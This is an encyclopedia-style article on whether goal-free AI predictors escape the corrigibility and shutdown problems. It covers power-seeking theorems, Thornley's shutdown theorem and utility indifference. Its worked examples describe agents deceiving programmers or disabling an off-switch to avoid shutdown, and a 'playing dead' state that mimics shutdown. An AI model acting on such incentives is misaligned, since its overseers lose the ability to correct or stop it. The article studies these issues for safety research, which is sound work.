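# Whether AI systems without goals avoid the corrigibility and shutdown problems

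## What corrigibility, shutdown and goal-free systems are

Some AI researchers hold that an AI system without goals would let its operators switch it off or change it, because it would have no reason to resist. The usual worry about AI agents is that they have a reason to prevent both, since an agent achieves less of its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in a small field have looked for ways to make agents accept correction anyway, a disposition they call corrigibility. If the claim about goal-free systems is right, a developer could skip that work by building a system that only predicts.

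The main current version of the idea is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the research organisation LawZero for a system that answers questions with probabilities and has no goals of its own. People were proposing the same move long before LawZero existed, though, and the argument does not depend on the details of one design. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An AI system resists shutdown or correction only if resisting would serve some goal that it has.
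2. Developers can train a highly capable predictor that has no goals.
3. The system that people actually run, with the predictor inside it, has no goals either.
4. So that system has no reason to resist shutdown or correction.
5. A system with no reason to resist gives its operators all the correctability they need.
6. So nobody needs corrigibility research for such systems.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the other four are premises of different kinds. The claim that resistance requires a goal is a thesis about agents in general. Whether a capable predictor can lack goals is partly an engineering question, and what people then build around it is their choice. Whether non-resistance is enough depends on what operators need from a corrigible system.

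### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. On their account a corrigible agent meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
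4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as the system changes, so that any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

If a designer adds a penalty for deception to an agent that has an incentive to deceive, the agent then has an incentive to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by fitting a refrigerating element. They wanted a system that "never experiences such incentives in the first place". Advocates of goal-free systems want the same thing, so their proposal is less a rival to corrigibility research than a candidate solution to the same problem, from outside the class of utility-maximising agents that the 2015 paper analysed.

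A system without goals would meet some of the four requirements better than others. It would tolerate alteration, as a pocket calculator does, but tolerating is only the weaker half of that requirement. It would have no motive to deceive anyone. It would also have no reason to meet the repair requirement, because a system that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button works has no more reason to report a broken button than to break one. Preserving correctability is an intermediate case. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, accepts an agent that has no preference for modifying itself or building other agents, as an alternative to one with a motive to keep its successors corrigible.

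Some definitions of corrigibility require less. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines corrigible agents as those with no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. A goal-free system meets that definition almost automatically. The premise that non-resistance is enough therefore looks almost true by definition under this short definition but doubtful under the long one, and people who disagree about it may just be using different definitions.

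Switching a system off is the crudest form of correction, and researchers have studied it as a small test case for the rest. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for artificial agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) don't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. The second condition bans causing a press because an agent with something to gain from shutdown might do harm on purpose to get its operators to press the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this ban because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it.

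Thornley's problem is narrower than corrigibility. It leaves out repairing the button, for instance, and accepting changes to the agent's design. But it requires the agent to pursue goals competently, which a goal-free system cannot do, so a pure predictor does not solve the problem as Thornley states it. Advocates of predictors propose doing without the agent, or at least without that kind of agent. The obvious reply, which Thornley gives in a footnote, is that if the only systems we can reliably shut down are not useful, developers may build useful ones that we can't shut down. So the predictors must also be useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses: helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers to build still more capable AI safely.

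A system also needs more than a goal to resist shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Whatever it wants (or, in Thornley's gloss, acts like it wants), MuZero shuts down on request because it doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. So the fact that current software doesn't resist shutdown is weak evidence that it lacks goals. A highly capable predictor would know what an off-switch is, so ignorance would not prevent it from resisting.

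### Why a goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it attaches no value to its own survival. If someone switches it off halfway to the kitchen, it won't fetch the coffee. A robot that can work this out has a reason to keep people away from its switch. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell says in a line Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, help with almost any final goal.

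Philosophers dispute how much follows from instrumental convergence. Thorstad points out that survival can help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole, which might include respecting what people want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three challenges to a well-known formal version of the argument, one of which is that feasible technical fixes would remove the threat.

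Instrumental convergence, if true, shows that having a goal is usually enough to give a system a reason to resist shutdown. It doesn't follow that a system without a goal will not resist, which is what the argument for goal-free systems needs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that language models which learn to predict human text may also learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Such a model could resist shutdown as a person would, without having worked out that resistance serves any purpose.

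It seems reasonable to reply that a model which reliably acts like a self-preserving person has a goal in every sense that matters. On that view, resistance still requires a goal, but more things count as goals, so a developer who wants to train a predictor without goals has more to rule out.

### Predictors and the three components of agency

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability. For example, if someone asks whether a drug will treat a lung disease, the predictor might return 0.3. In LawZero's design, each query consists of a context $x$ and a statement $y$, and the predictor $Q$ returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true given $x$.

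The target of the estimate is the posterior, $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$. It is obtained by taking a prior $P_0$, which assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, and updating it by Bayes' rule on a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ items. The prior and the data together determine one correct answer to each well-posed query. This matters for safety because a system that always gave that answer would have no room to choose a different one for the sake of its effects. A real neural network only approximates the posterior, so it still has some room to do this.

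Such a predictor needs a lot of information about agents, because many questions are about what people or other AI systems will do. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues relies on the difference between forecasting an agent's behaviour and being an agent that chooses its forecasts to influence events. For example, a system can predict that a chess player will sacrifice a bishop without having the goal of making either player win.

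Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, keeps this division. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can do almost nothing except show a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some states of the environment to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. Intelligence covers acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it.

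According to the 2025 paper, an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the means to act on the world) to pose the dangers of an uncontrolled agent, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may have intelligence and goals but lacks affordances. LawZero wants to keep intelligence and reduce the other two, partly so that one safeguard remains if the other fails. Reducing affordances can't remove all the risk, because even a system confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the operators who read its output, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. A predictor is also of little use if nobody reads its predictions. LawZero's approach therefore depends mostly on the absence of goals.

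Both papers illustrate that absence with a pair of classifiers. The arithmetic is short enough to do here. Suppose a classifier looks at medical scans and reports a probability $q$ that a scan shows a tumour, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of scans of a certain kind do. Training on log-likelihood charges the classifier $-\log q$ for each scan with a tumour and $-\log(1-q)$ for each scan without. The average charge is

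$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=p$. The classifier does best by reporting the true frequency. Now let the designers put double weight on tumours. The average charge becomes

$$-2p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=2p/(1+p)$. If one scan in ten shows a tumour, the classifier learns to report about 0.18 instead of 0.1. The designers may have a good reason for this (a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm), but the tilt comes from them and not from the scans. On LawZero's account the double-weighted classifier has a preference and the plain one is not goal-directed, because log-likelihood follows naturally from the business of making observations.

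The example is less decisive than it looks, because the tilted classifier does not prefer a world with more tumours and has no more reason than the plain one to interfere with an off-switch. The difference between them is an arbitrary choice in the training objective. An objective without such choices can still produce a network with preferences about the world, and a tilted one can produce a network that is biased but harmless.

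### Three places where goals may be absent

"Goal-free" can describe the objective used to train a system, the behaviour the system learns, or the whole deployed system. A language model can be goal-free in one of these senses but not in another. Its first phase of training rewards it for giving high probability to the next word of human text, an objective that doesn't rank any state of the world above another.

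It is harder to say whether the learned behaviour is goal-directed. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model is not goal-directed as a predictive model of its training text, but that it often behaves like an agent when people sample text from it, because agents wrote the text it imitates. Further training can also give the model goals, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results.

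A system can gain a goal at deployment without any change to the model. Someone can write a scaffold, which is ordinary code around the model that decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers. If the scaffold repeatedly asks what a person would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and reports the result to the model, the scaffold and model together pursue that goal. Bengio and colleagues described this loop in 2025 as a way a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident.

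The Scientist AI has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, as well as a predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues claim that the predictor is neutral, but they do not claim that the whole system is free of goals. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral predictor judges them. The safety of the rest of the system therefore depends on the predictor making the final judgment.

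The three senses call for different evidence. Anyone with access to the training code can inspect the objective. Finding out what a large network has learned takes experiments, or a theoretical argument about what training is likely to produce. Whether a deployed system is goal-free depends on what other people attach to the predictor, so studying the predictor alone cannot settle it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a predictor for what its deployed answers would bring about. From that and further assumptions, they argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their guarantees explicitly exclude the safety of agents built on the predictor. In terms of the six steps, they defend the premise that developers can train a goal-free predictor, but not the premise that whatever people run will also be goal-free.

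### From oracles and tools to the Scientist AI

The older name for an AI that only answers questions is an oracle, and the claim that it needs no goals was already familiar in 2008. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, reports that people who reinvent the oracle usually begin by saying, "It wouldn't need any goals at all. It would just answer questions." They conclude that it wouldn't need to be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI that shares humane values. This is nearly the whole argument, though Yudkowsky attributes it to unnamed people he thought were mistaken.

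Yudkowsky replied that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. He argued that good answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so to find one the system must choose efficient strategies, gather information and perhaps improve its own code. This conflates optimisation with having a preference about the world outside the computer. Searching for a good answer is an optimisation process, but it need not involve such a preference. The subgoals he lists are the stronger part of his argument, because a system that gathers information by acting, or rewrites itself, has started to affect the world in order to answer better.

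An early forum post, *Neutral AI*, made the proposal in nearly the terms used today. A friendly AI shares our goals and an unfriendly one has goals that conflict with ours, so the post suggested an AI with no goals at all. Its example was Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that does nothing until someone asks it a question. A physicist who asks such a system whether the Higgs boson exists does not want it to turn the Earth into a supercollider to find out. According to the post, programs without this risk already existed but couldn't do much, and the open question was how powerful a program could be while staying safe.

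Researchers writing about oracles, AI systems that act only by answering questions, mostly assumed at the time that these systems had motives. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied ways to control a superintelligent oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to that picture in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (as MIRI was then called). The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. He argued that the institute imagined an oracle as an agent in a box, when most software is not an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky called this kind of system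 a tool, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to a 2011 exchange between him and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person to read. A general AI that was a tool would have "no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind", and it would be a category error to say that it wants something. Karnofsky also thought that it could make earlier work on Friendliness theory moot because it would help so much in thinking the problem through, which is a different reason from the one in the six steps. Commenters on the post replied that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, and that people would do it.

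The Scientist AI differs from both earlier proposals in how it is supposed to lack goals. Karnofsky expected to avoid goals by leaving out the instruction to execute, and researchers working on oracles tried to contain a mind that had already formed. LawZero's researchers want to train the predictor so that goals do not form, and they have become more cautious in describing how far this succeeds. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the proposal "eliminates goal-directedness". In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the aim as "a marked lack of goal-directedness". Their overview also comes closest to the central claim, stating that a highly intelligent system with vast affordances but no goals "has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". By the summer of 2026 Bengio and colleagues were calling the predictor "highly unlikely to develop preferences at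 all". They do not conclude that safety work would become unnecessary, and in the 2025 paper they call for guardrails that block answers whose estimated risk of harm is too high, as well as legislation and international treaties.

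## Why agents with goals avoid shutdown, and whether the theorems cover predictors

The coffee robot has a reason to guard its off-switch, but one example doesn't show how common such reasons are. Since 2019, researchers have published several theorems about how common they are. Each assumes that the agent wants something, or that something steers it as a want would. Whether the theorems cover a predictor therefore depends on whether anything in it could play that role.

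### Optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward. Turner and colleagues fix the world and ask what is optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have.

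Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a corridor with three rooms, where it picks one room and stays there for ever. The reward for each place is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, so it heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states (shutdown and the three rooms) is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is best for three quarters of reward functions. With $n$ rooms, the fraction is $n/(n+1)$.

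Avoiding shutdown is usually best for the agent in this calculation because there are three ways of staying on and only one of being off, not because the agent has a drive to survive. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares shutdown with the corridor, and avoids shutdown for only half of the reward functions.

The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose the rewards are 9 for shutdown and 6, 4 and 1 for the rooms, so that shutdown is best. Swapping the 9 with each of the other numbers in turn gives three reward functions for which survival is best. Turner and colleagues count such permutations. They prove that, for agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, at least as many permutations favour ending up somewhere else as favour staying in any given state. Since an agent that has shut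 down can't go anywhere else, they conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possible endings within reach.

"Power" has a technical meaning in this work. A state's power is the average, over reward functions, of what an optimal agent can go on to collect from there:

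$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$, $\gamma$ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the toy case has power 1/2 and the corridor has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Seeking power in this sense only means moving to a state where the agent can do more, as a student does by going to medical school.

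The theorems make the strong assumption that the agent acts optimally, for a reward function over states, in a finite world that it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also count every permutation of a reward function equally, though they note that designers may be more likely to specify some than others. They conjecture, but do not prove, the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at other agents' expense.

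It isn't clear that a predictor has a reward function over states, let alone an optimal policy for one. But if optimality were the only assumption that mattered, the theorem would also not cover many agents.

### Agents that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. A satisficer, for example, picks at random among the options that are good enough. If any reward above 5 counts as good enough in the toy case with rewards of 9, 6, 4 and 1, two of the four end states qualify. Shutdown is one of those two in half of the permutations, and in those the satisficer shuts down half the time. It never shuts down in the other permutations, so its chance of shutdown across all of them is again one in four.

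The reason is a symmetry. If a procedure always picks one of the four end states, and its choice depends only on the numbers, not on which state has which number, then it must pick each state equally often over all the permutations. This holds whether the procedure takes the highest number, the lowest, a random one, or the best of a few random draws. Turner and Tadepalli prove results of this kind for all of these procedures, and for any other that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

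Their general condition is retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has some setting that we can vary, such as a utility function, and suppose that some values of the setting lead it to shutdown. The procedure is retargetable if permuting each of those values in $n$ different ways gives $n$ distinct settings that lead it to something else. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least $n$ times as many settings then favour the something else. In the toy case $n$ is 3, which gives the three quarters. (The 2019 theorem guarantees only half.)

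It matters whether the procedure chooses between actions or outcomes. Driving to a random destination requires keeping the car on the road, while turning the steering wheel at random does not. A learning algorithm can also be too weak to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never got out of the first room. Rewards outside that room could not have drawn it out, because it never found them. The two speculate that better algorithms will usually be more retargetable, since a good training method works for many tasks.

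A predictor's training is retargetable too. If we swap the labels on medical scans, the classifier learns to report tumours where it would have reported healthy tissue. This seems harmless because the labels control what the classifier reports, not what happens to anyone. Turner and Tadepalli say their results seem less concerning for systems that we can retarget only over actions, not over final outcomes, but they add that such systems also seem less useful.

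### Agents that learn a goal in training

Both results hold for most settings, but developers don't choose settings at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to address this by adding a simple model of training. They assume that training gives the agent a reward function that makes its behaviour on the training data optimal, and that every such function is equally likely. This function need not be the one the designers used.

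Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or go to states that it never visited in training, and it can keep returning to one of those states indefinitely. If shutting down is optimal under a learned reward function, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and that other state makes shutting down no longer optimal, provided the agent is patient enough. The original and swapped reward functions are equally likely, because training included neither state and so couldn't favour one function over the other. With more states of this kind there are more swaps, and the probability that the agent shuts down willingly falls towards zero.

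For a predictor, the first assumption is the doubtful one. Training gives it some function from questions to probabilities, but advocates of predictors dispute whether that function contains anything like a reward function over states of the world.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's theorem involves no counting. It concerns a single agent with preferences over lotteries, which here means probability distributions over the ways the future might go. The agent faces a shutdown button and can leave it alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. In plain words, the six conditions as Thorstad restates them are:

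1. Whether the agent prefers one option to another doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Given a better and a worse lottery, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
4. If it is indifferent between two possible results, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
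5. It works out what it would choose later and uses that to decide what to do now.
6. It doesn't care about interfering with the button as such, only about what follows.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the lottery it expects with the button unpressed to the one it expects with the button pressed. If it prefers the lottery with the button pressed, it will reliably cause the button to be pressed.

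For illustration, suppose the chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it interferes to stop a press, and 0.9 if it tries to get the button pressed. The agent's chances of carrying on are then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. If it prefers to carry on, the third condition implies that it prefers the 0.9 chance, which it gets by interfering to stop a press. The sixth implies that the interference itself gives it no reason to choose otherwise.

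If interfering has no downside, an agent that slightly prefers to carry on will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed as reliably as one that strongly prefers to. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper on AI agents that summarises Thornley's three theorems, adds that agents will often interfere even when doing so has a downside. It also notes that patience and the ability to tell options apart make an agent more useful but can strengthen its incentive to interfere.

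If the agent has no preference either way, the theorem doesn't apply. Thornley's own design for agents relies on this exception, and advocates of predictors in effect rely on it too, because a system with no preferences between states of the world has none between being on and being off. But the theorem puts no lower limit on the strength of the preference, so it covers weak preferences as well as strong ones. A developer who can show only that a predictor's preferences are weak would also have to show that the predictor stood to lose more than it gained by interfering.

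### What could act as a reward function in a predictor

Together, the theorems require a ranking of states of the world and actions that affect which state comes about. Whether a predictor has both depends on how people train and use it.

For a predictor that learns from fixed data, such as a million old scans with known diagnoses, the obvious candidate for a reward function is its loss. In a Markov decision process, each scan would be a state and each reported probability an action. The report doesn't affect which scan comes next, so every policy visits the same states equally often, and any reward function over states gives every policy the same total. The actual loss does separate policies, because it depends on the report as well as the scan. But it ranks reports about a given scan, and has no term for what happens after someone reads the report. This training objective doesn't meet the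 assumptions of any of the four theorems in a way that gives the predictor a reason to stay switched on.

That is reassuring about the objective, but it doesn't establish what behaviour the network learns. A network could fit every old scan perfectly and still behave unexpectedly when asked about its own replacement.

The second case is a predictor that affects the outcomes it is scored on. For example, a forecaster might publish the chance that a bank will fail. Depositors read the forecast, some withdraw their money, and the developers train the forecaster on what happens next. The forecast changes the state of the world, and a high score may be easier to get in some states than in others. If training also favours a high total score over a long run of forecasts, the score can act as the reward function, and the theorems may apply.

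Whether such a forecaster would avoid shutdown or seek it can depend on an arbitrary constant. If its score for each forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the score is never above zero, so a system that maximises its total score does best by making no more forecasts. If ten points are added to every score, the best report on any single question stays the same, but each further forecast usually raises the total, so the system does best by carrying on. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, mention an earlier result similar to the first case, in which an agent whose rewards are all negative, except for a zero in its "death" state, shuts down as soon as it can. In Thornley's terms, the first forecaster prefers the pressed lottery and the second prefers the unpressed one. A developer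 who trains on each forecast separately, with no credit for later ones, removes this particular incentive.

In the third case, someone asks the predictor about plans. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of fetching coffee if nobody switches it off, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will. The predictor should give a success probability of about 0.94 for going straight to the kitchen and 0.99 for disabling the off-switch first. Both answers are correct, and the predictor can give them without having any goals about coffee or switches. Instrumental convergence, so far as it is true, is a fact about which plans work, so an accurate predictor's answers will reflect it.

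Suppose a user asks a predictor how likely each plan is to get coffee, and a person or a program then always carries out the plan with the highest probability of success. This combination picks plans by their outcomes, and the user can replace coffee with any other goal by changing the question. That makes it a retargetable procedure in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, with the question as the setting. Where staying on leaves more outcomes within reach, their theorem can cover the combination even though it doesn't cover the predictor alone. This is a problem for the argument that systems without goals avoid shutdown problems, because people want a predictor that can assess plans for many different goals, and that ability also makes the combination retargetable.

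### What else an advocate of predictors would have to show

Like instrumental convergence, the theorems give sufficient but not necessary conditions for a system to avoid shutdown. A computer worm that reinstalls itself whenever it is deleted has no reward function and no preferences over lotteries, yet it is hard to get rid of. If the worm has a goal in a loose sense, then the theorems' conditions are not the right test for goals.

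Anyone who argues that predictors avoid these problems therefore needs positive evidence that the trained network answers equally well whether or not a question bears on its own correction or replacement, and that its answers don't depend on the effects they would have. They also need evidence that the program around the network stops when told to, whatever predictor it contains. All three conditions must hold in deployment as well as in testing.

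Gunter and colleagues studied the last of these, asking whether a system that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting will also not resist it in a similar one. They show that this holds for near-optimal agents, with one exception. If every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward shuts down in fewer than $N$ steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best shuts down in fewer than $N+1$ steps. In the exception, which they call "playing dead", the agent instead goes to a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, and an agent that goes there is no longer safe.

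Their second result needs no reward function, so it is more relevant to predictors. They treat a language model as a fixed rule that takes in text and outputs the next piece of text, and they measure how similar two inputs are by the distance between the model's internal representations of them. If the output can't change too abruptly as the input changes, the probability of shutdown can fall only at a limited rate as deployment becomes less like testing. A predictor, or a program built around one, could plausibly meet conditions like these.

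However, the result only extends good behaviour that somebody has already established. Its standard for good behaviour also allows a system to resist for a while, or even influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility would not allow that.

### Whether the theorems hold even for agents

In June 2026 Thorstad argued that the theorems need further premises before they show anything alarming about agents, let alone predictors. He was challenging the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that would let people shut it down when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

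*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges the counting theorems with the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in one room at 2 each, and two states in another room at 1 each. This agent will shut itself down. Many permutations of its values would make it stay on, but it acts on the values it has. Similarly, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would be a robber if we swapped the two values, but that doesn't mean they narrowly escaped becoming one. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with those values, and Turner and colleagues' model can't settle whether it could, because the model doesn't include a training process.

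The same paper also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that the agent can wander around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most optimal agents will go there. So either there is an easy fix, or a sensible agent would notice that all of Dreamland amounts to being switched off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

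This seems a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't answer the informal argument about the coffee robot, which depends on what the agent wants and not on how many states there are. A robot that wants to fetch coffee can't do it from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains.

Krakovna and Kramar do model training, but they assume that every reward function that fits the training data is equally likely. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that finds an unattended albino snake, having met nothing like it in training. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, the agent is at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away, and each further option, such as frightening children with it, makes walking away even less likely. Real systems don't learn like that. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, and a model that has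 learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour them in new situations.

A defender could drop the assumption of equal probabilities and say that it is enough if a modest share of training runs go wrong, since one badly behaved system could do a lot of damage. That is reasonable, but the argument would then depend mainly on evidence about training, and the theorem would add little.

Thorstad's reply to Thornley starts with a dog that would rather eat what is in its mouth but drops it when told to. By contrast, Thornley's agent chooses without anyone having asked it to shut down. If people can ask first, the request is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, so the agent may no longer prefer to carry on. An agent that cares about what people want will also distinguish between obeying a request and defying it, so it will no longer meet the sixth condition.

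Both points assume that the agent cares about people's preferences. An agent that wants only coffee learns from the request that someone is about to press the button, which gives it a reason to hurry. Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Defenders will say that nobody yet knows how to ensure even that much concern for people in a highly capable system. Each side asks the other to defend an assumption about what training produces. Thornley's theorem doesn't resolve this because it takes the agent's preferences as given.

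Alexander Turner, the lead author of the two counting papers, has become a sharp critic of how people use them. The 2022 paper already warned in a footnote that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce systems best understood as pursuing their reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner argues that reward in current methods controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and that it is a mistake to assume the network will come to want reward. The essay, in which Turner claims to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", attributes thousands of hours spent proving power-seeking theorems to this mistake.

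We cannot tell which function training will find by counting the functions that fit the data. Turner illustrates this with a quoted example in which researchers trained a network on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers, out of about 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. If training picked among these functions at random, the network would have learned nothing about addition in general, but it did generalise.

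The example also applies to predictors. Many of the functions that fit a predictor's training data answer honestly on familiar questions and strategically on questions about shutdown. By Turner's argument, their number is no evidence that training will find one. But if the counting theorems are a poor guide to which agents will resist shutdown, the fact that they don't cover predictors is little reassurance. The case that predictors avoid the shutdown problem has to rest on how training works and what it produces.

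Turner's essay sets aside systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. The first danger Turner still takes seriously is that people will use scaffolding to turn models into agents and then tell them to carry out large projects.

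## Making an agent indifferent to its off-switch

Developers who build agents anyway need a way to keep an agent's goals from giving it a reason to resist shutdown. The oldest technical proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses its off-switch. The agent then resembles a goal-free system with respect to shutdown but keeps its other goals. Researchers have studied the method since 2010 and understand its strengths and limits fairly well.

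### Armstrong's proposal

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up if it turns against people. A very capable AI could get round this by first taking control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI value being blown up as highly as succeeding. It might still turn against people, but it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan that doesn't involve seizing it is simpler and less likely to fail.

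The obvious way to do this is to give destruction the same utility as successful defection. But the designers would have to know what that utility was, and if they knew, they would simply lower it. Armstrong instead ties the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and adjusts the AI's utility in the worlds where the explosion happens. Let $u$ be the original utility function. The new function $v$ is the same as $u$ if there is no explosion. If there is one, it is

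$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0),$$

where $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ are the utilities that the AI expects with and without the explosion, given everything that has happened so far. The subtraction cancels what the AI expects from being blown up, and the addition replaces it with what the AI expects from carrying on. Armstrong proves that an AI maximising $v$ makes the same decisions before the event, however likely the explosion is. The designers need access to the utility function, but they don't need to understand it.

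Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits Armstrong's report with the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. Armstrong cautioned that an AI that rewrites itself might keep the adjustment and still defeat its purpose, for example by raising the value of defection in cases the adjustment doesn't cover.

### The correction term

In 2015 Soares and colleagues put the idea into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$. The programmers then either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent makes an observation $o$ that tells it which. Finally it takes a second action $a_2$. The programmers have written one utility function for normal work, $U_N$, and another that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. The agent maximises a composite of the two:

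$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{without a press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{with a press.}\end{cases}$$

The correction term $f$ is the difference between two conditional expectations:

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The term is the utility the agent expects from normal operation if nobody presses the button, minus the utility it expects from shutdown if somebody does. It doesn't depend on $a_2$, so it doesn't change what the agent does after a press, and the agent still shuts down.

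Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 1, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Without the correction, the agent expects $0.5\times10+0.5\times1=5.5$. Now suppose it can reduce the chance of a press to 0.1 by deceiving the programmers, but the effort lowers the value of normal operation to 8. It then expects $0.9\times8+0.1\times1=7.3$, so it deceives them. It would do so as long as the effort lowered the value of normal operation by less than 4.

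With the correction, $f$ is 9 if the agent leaves the button alone, so shutdown also counts as 10 and the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If it deceives the programmers, normal operation is worth 8, $f$ falls to 7, and it expects 8 in both cases. The agent now does worse by interfering with the button if interfering lowers the value of normal operation at all.

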